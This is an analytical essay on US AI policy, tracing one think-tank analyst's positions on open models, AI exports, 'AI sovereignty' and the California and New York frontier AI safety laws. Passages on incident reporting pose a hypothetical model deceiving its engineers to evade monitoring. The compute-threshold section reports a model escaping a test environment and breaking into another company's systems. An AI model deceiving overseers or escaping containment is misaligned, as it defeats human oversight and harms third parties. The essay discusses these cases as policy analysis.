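China had a head start in Africa. According to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, 52 African countries and the African Union had signed agreements with China by March 2025, mostly building on older programs for roads, networks and payment systems. It's less clear how much a free model adds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed DeepSeek's R1 model but warned that African countries still lacked computing power, data centers and research laboratories. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* estimates that R1 costs about 3 percent as much to run as closed rivals, but says many developers still can't get the chips. Renting computers to these developers may bring more influence than giving them a model.

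Open models appeal to governments that fear dependence in large part because the maker cannot control downloaded copies. That lack of control also makes an open model a weaker tool of foreign policy than a cloud contract.

In December 2025 Omaar moderated a panel on Capitol Hill with speakers from Nvidia, the company Radiant Intel and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The event summary, ITIF's *The State of Open-Source AI and Why It Matters* (2025), describes the discussion by topic and does not attribute positions to the speakers. It gives a performance gap between open and closed models of about 8 percent in early 2024 and 1.7 percent by February 2025. The other topics were practical: researchers can test an open model on different chips, adapt it to a narrow task or examine how it works internally, and smaller companies can build products on it. (Castro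 alone signed the Center's March 2024 filing on open weights.)

The security objection grew stronger as open models improved. In October 2026 a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced that model's ability to write such attacks before releasing its weights. This helps against casual misuse, but a skilled person with the weights may be able to train the ability back in. The shared safety standards and free testing tools in Omaar's submission would help defenders, but they would not make it possible to recall a dangerous model after its release.

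American politicians also worried that the best open models were Chinese. AFP's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) reported in December 2025 that a growing number of American programmers and companies were using them. By July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was meeting a leading senator on intelligence issues to calm such fears, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models* (2026).

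Omaar expected open models to create ties abroad, but such ties were forming inside the United States, in China's favor, as American companies freely chose Chinese models. Washington could not reverse this just by avoiding undue restrictions on open models, as Omaar had asked. American developers would also have to publish open models that those companies preferred.

### The submission and the Action Plan

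The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Several parts of it resemble what Omaar had asked for in March.

| Subject | Omaar's submission | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Plans and public goals for each sector | Efforts in particular fields, with regulatory sandboxes in health care, energy and agriculture |
| Export controls | Put market share first, but close gaps in the supply chain | Stronger enforcement and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment |
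| Data | A foundation for public and private data | Better scientific datasets |
| Procurement | Voluntary standard contract terms | Simpler purchasing |
| AI safety institute | Keep it and refocus it on testing after release | A continued role in standards and evaluation tools |
| Abroad | Partnerships in Africa | Export of American chips, models and software to allies |
| Open models | No undue restrictions | Active support, including better access to computing |

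The plan matches Omaar's work most closely on open models. FedScoop (2025) quotes the plan's argument that these models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic" value, which is nearly Omaar's point about soft power. The data proposals differ more, because Omaar wanted to cover industry and public services as well as science.

None of this shows that Omaar influenced the plan. The government received more than 10,000 comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), and many of them must have asked for faster adoption and less regulation. Anthropic and a wholesalers' association also said that the plan reflected their advice, in a collection of praise the White House published as *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The idea that open models spread a country's influence was common by then,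 and Omaar attributed it to "some experts" in her submission.

The same collection quotes only the first half of Omaar's statement for the Center, *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*. In the second half, Omaar said Americans would support the effort only if they saw real improvements, such as lower energy bills, better health care and faster help after disasters. This repeated the argument about structural transformation. That November the administration started the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the Center publicized Omaar's approval of it. Omaar had always supported AI for discovery, but discovery seemed to need less help than the other half of the distinction.

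### Exports and "AI sovereignty"

An order that President Trump signed alongside the plan led to the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025. Under the program, companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, software, models and services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Omaar supported the exports but disliked the promise of "AI sovereignty" that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had made to buyers at a meeting in South Korea.

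*AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (Omaar, 2025) distinguished two meanings of "AI sovereignty." A country may want to build its own AI and stop depending on foreigners, or it may accept foreign AI and dictate the terms. Omaar called both protectionism. The main example was Britain, which welcomed American companies but planned to favor computing centers on British soil for important government projects. Omaar argued that a server's location doesn't make it secure and that foreign firms must obey British privacy law anyway. Omaar also blamed Washington, whose tariffs had given British companies a reason to fear relying on American technology.

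The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program*, which Omaar wrote in December 2025, turned this into conditions. Partner countries could set rules for AI within their borders, but could not shut out American companies or favor their own. This was milder than the earlier article, which treated even setting terms for foreign AI as suspect. Omaar also advised the Commerce Department to leave alone the deals that companies were making by themselves, focus on markets that were hard to enter, and talk about money and security instead of shared values.

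Omaar suggested that allies share the work. Washington and Paris would jointly promote the open models that Nvidia was developing with the French company Mistral, and the program would use British, Canadian, Swedish and German aid networks in Africa. Omaar repeated this advice before the February summit in New Delhi, in *The India AI Impact Summit Is An Opportunity to Clarify the Role* (2026).

The Center also held a preparatory event in Washington with an Indian think tank, funded partly by Google. *Event Recap* (Omaar and Kertai, 2026) mostly reports the speakers' views. A development researcher said that many places lack simple voice and text-message services more than they lack powerful models. Another speaker suggested refurbished chips for India, because running applications doesn't require the newest hardware. A Google Cloud manager argued that Indian developers need data centers in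 India to comply with local rules and keep control of their data. This was a good commercial case for a $15 billion Google project there, but it fits poorly with Omaar's view that location matters little.

At the summit the administration still used the word "sovereign," which Omaar wanted it to drop. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" from America. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, thought this was sovereignty on Washington's terms, at a time when many countries were trying to depend less on the United States. But companies showed interest in the program, submitting 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

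That June, those countries gained a better argument than any Omaar had considered. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Access returned on July 1, but any hospital or ministry abroad that relied on the models had lost them overnight because of a decision in Washington. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats sovereignty partly as insurance against such a loss of access. Omaar's objection to the British policy, that local servers are no more secure, concerns break-ins and privacy and doesn't address this risk.

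Local servers alone would not have solved the problem either if the model on them belonged to an American company that had to obey the order, but a copy of an open model would have kept running. African leaders seem to have recognized this. Their Nairobi declaration that month called for both open-weight AI and digital sovereignty, according to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026). Omaar had argued for open-weight AI but against digital sovereignty. American open models could give such countries much of the independence they want without closing their markets to American firms, and the proposal to promote the Nvidia and Mistral models abroad was a step toward this.

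## State AI safety laws and the case for a single federal law, October 2025 to 2026

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and mainly requires AI companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. In *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, published in October 2025, Omaar approved of much of this but opposed the law because a state, rather than Congress, had passed it.

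### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

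Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only models that give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of their developer or user.

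Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and provide an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

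Omaar praised the incident reports because they let regulators learn from real failures, which had been the core of the 2024 case for checking AI systems after release. Omaar also liked the whistleblower protection and companies' freedom to write their own frameworks, since publishing the frameworks exposes companies to pressure from customers and the public. But Omaar thought the revenue threshold punished companies for their size instead of their risk, and that the compute threshold missed smaller but capable models. Omaar wrote that these flaws might not have outweighed the benefits in a federal law.

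In the article, Omaar gave the thresholds, deadlines and maximum fine correctly but overstated several duties. Omaar wrote that developers must notify the state before releasing a model and disclose whether access will be open-source or through an online interface. The law instead requires them to publish a report on their own websites no later than the release, and the report doesn't have to state the type of access. Large developers send risk summaries to the state only for models they use internally. Omaar also left out that the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

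### From approval to opposition

Omaar first argued that the law would fragment the American market. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so supporters expected its rules to become national in practice. Omaar replied that a company must obey the rules wherever it operates, not just where it is headquartered. Other states would copy California's idea but change the details, as they had done with privacy laws, and companies would spend money on duplicate compliance. Omaar concluded that state action on AI safety harms innovation "by definition".

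That conclusion is too strong. The harm depends on what other states do, and if they copied California word for word or accepted its filings, the extra burden would be small. That burden also has to be weighed against the benefits Omaar had just described, and until Congress passes a law, the alternative to a state law is no law.

Omaar's second argument was partly an answer to SB 53's supporters, who presented the law as a bridge until Congress acts because it gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Omaar thought SB 53 would delay a federal law because, once enacted, its provisions would become the left-most position in the national debate, and Republicans would measure every concession from there. Omaar's example was Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the push for preemption and opposed any national framework modeled on California's.

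Omaar also argued that states can't do the job because their regulators "cannot compel developers beyond their borders". This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, in which companies had to comply with every state's rules wherever they were based. A state can usually regulate a company that does business there, but it has much less power over a developer that doesn't, or over someone misusing a model elsewhere. Those limits are a good reason to want a federal law as well, but they don't make the state law useless.

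### One incident under two laws

New York soon provided a test of the fragmentation argument. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The version they had passed in June banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The amended version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, is much closer to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

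Omaar responded in January 2026 with *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*. The Center later revised the article to match the final law and explained in an editor's note that the first version was based on older drafts of the law.

Suppose a privately held company with $2 billion in revenue sells a model above the compute threshold in both states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Both states' laws count this as a critical safety incident.

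| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report due | March 16 | 9 a.m. on March 4 |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Fee to fund the regulator | None | A share of its costs |
| Ownership disclosure | None | Everyone with 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years |

New York's deadline is 72 hours after the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four items as California's law: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. So the company can write one report by Thursday morning, send it to both states, and amend it later. If the incident put lives at imminent risk, both laws would require a warning within 24 hours.

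The fee and the ownership statement are extra obligations that apply even in a year without incidents. The statute sets no amount for the fee. In a hypothetical case where the New York office cost $10 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.1 percent of this company's revenue. The company must renew the ownership statement at least every two years. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

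Omaar called this burden a "compliance tax", which is a fair description of the fee, but the revised article still contains mistakes. It treats whistleblower protection as something the laws share, although the amendments removed it from New York's. It applies the 5 percent ownership rule to every company, but publicly traded companies only have to list owners of at least 50 percent, and most have no such owner. The conclusion says New York adopted "a different set of thresholds", which may be left over from the first version, since the article explains earlier that the main thresholds are the same.

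### Does one of the states have to be wrong?

In Omaar's view, either California's rule is inadequate or New York's demand for faster reports is unnecessary. Either way, Omaar argued, each state has written into law a provisional judgment that ought to improve over time.

This argument works only if there is one correct deadline. A faster report gives officials more time to react, while a slower one contains more facts, and reasonable people can weigh those differently. The same reasoning would count against a federal law that Congress later improved, since the amendment would imply that the original was inadequate.

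The judgments in the state laws are also less fixed than Omaar suggested. Each year from January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the main definitions in the state's law. New York's office can write new rules itself and recommend changes to the statute. California's legislature may ignore the recommendations, but Congress could also ignore advice on a federal law.

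A company covered by both laws will probably send its 72-hour report to California too, so nobody will learn much about whether 15 days would have been better. This weakens the usual defense of different state laws, which is that they let everyone compare results. Omaar could have made this point instead of the dilemma, and it would have been harder to answer.

### How closely the state laws agree

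The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, published the most direct reply to the fragmentation argument. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) pointed out that New York had copied many passages from SB 53 and that the two laws' central transparency duties were identical. They concluded that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of preemption had predicted.

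Omaar and the Carnegie writers mostly agree on what the differences are but disagree on how much they cost, and the worked example supports Carnegie's view. The law firm Cooley also thinks a company could run one compliance program for both states if it keeps track of the exceptions. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* warns that New York's power to write new rules, which California's agency lacks, may widen the gap.

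Phillips-Robins and Singer also wrote that companies could satisfy New York's transparency standard by following an equivalent federal rule, as in California. But both states' statutes allow the substitution only for incident reports, and only after the state has approved the federal rule. New York still requires a copy of each report. A company would also have to keep publishing its framework for both states and paying New York's fee, whatever the federal rule required.

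By July 2026, OpenAI had welcomed legislation from California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another and together create a national standard before Congress does. Lehane still preferred a federal law, and warned that states adding their own provisions could produce a patchwork.

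OpenAI has to comply with these laws, so its support is decent evidence that they aren't crippling, though it may also prefer familiar, mild laws to unfamiliar, stricter ones. Illinois did roughly what Omaar had predicted, borrowing the idea and changing the details. It added independent checks of companies' disclosures, which neither California's law nor New York's final law requires. An outside audit takes much more work than sending the same incident report to a second office. OpenAI didn't object because it wants audits in the federal law too, but other developers might.

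### What Congress did

In the February 2024 article against SB 1047, Omaar wrote that it was "wrong" to think federal action was unlikely. Almost three years later, Congress had passed some narrower AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress also included provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI in the 2026 defense act, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

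By December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier developers or overridden the state laws. Two attempts to bar state AI regulation failed in 2025. The people Omaar called wrong have so far been right about federal action on the kind of law SB 1047 proposed.

Omaar's prediction about Republican resistance was less accurate than it first seemed. Phillips-Robins and Singer recount that a leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law. The published order left it out. In June 2026, eight months after Newsom signed SB 53, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It adopted much of SB 53's approach, including California's $500 million revenue threshold and a requirement that large developers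 publish safety frameworks.

This doesn't prove that SB 53 made a deal easier, because much else had changed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a marked shift in Washington after Anthropic announced in April its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Republicans might have moved just as far without SB 53, but the law clearly hadn't made its main ideas unacceptable to them.

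Preemption was harder to agree on. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought this clause made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

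Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act in July, with four cosponsors from both parties. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By December the main proposals no longer tried to override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

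- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed this version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, developers would have federal rules and could still face stricter ones in California or New York. Omaar wanted a federal law to replace the state rules, but these bills would add to them.

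Omaar correctly said in the October 2025 article that a lasting law overriding the states would have to go through Congress in the ordinary way, and that Republicans would need Democratic votes. They will need those votes even more once the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Control also gives the Democrats less reason to accept preemption in exchange for weak federal rules.

### The compute threshold

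Omaar's objection to the compute threshold has held up much better. On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed Anthropic's training data in response to a similar release from OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms had made it possible to train very capable models with less computing than legislators had assumed.

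SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a transparency report for a model below the training-compute threshold, or to report incidents involving it. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. "Most" allows for that possibility, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, thinks the company's strongest models probably exceed the threshold. The whistleblower section covers more models than the rest of the law, because it protects employees who warn about any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, whatever its training compute.

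In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, blamed this gap on reliance on the compute threshold, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

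Even a lower threshold might not have been enough. Under the law, an event counts as an incident only if it involves death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company could easily meet none of these conditions.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that an Anthropic-written bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In a law modeled on SB 53, the revenue threshold would address much of this objection, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would only have to publish the short report on each model, report incidents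 and protect whistleblowers. Omaar wanted to remove the revenue threshold, but it would make a lower compute threshold manageable for small companies.

Omaar proposed defining the covered models by what they can do. Kaplan now proposes something similar for deciding how fast companies should develop AI, with outside evaluators checking models' capabilities and their ability to escape monitoring. This would catch a dangerous model even if its developer had used little computing power. But a law based on capabilities would depend on testing models before release, which Omaar thought governments relied on too much.
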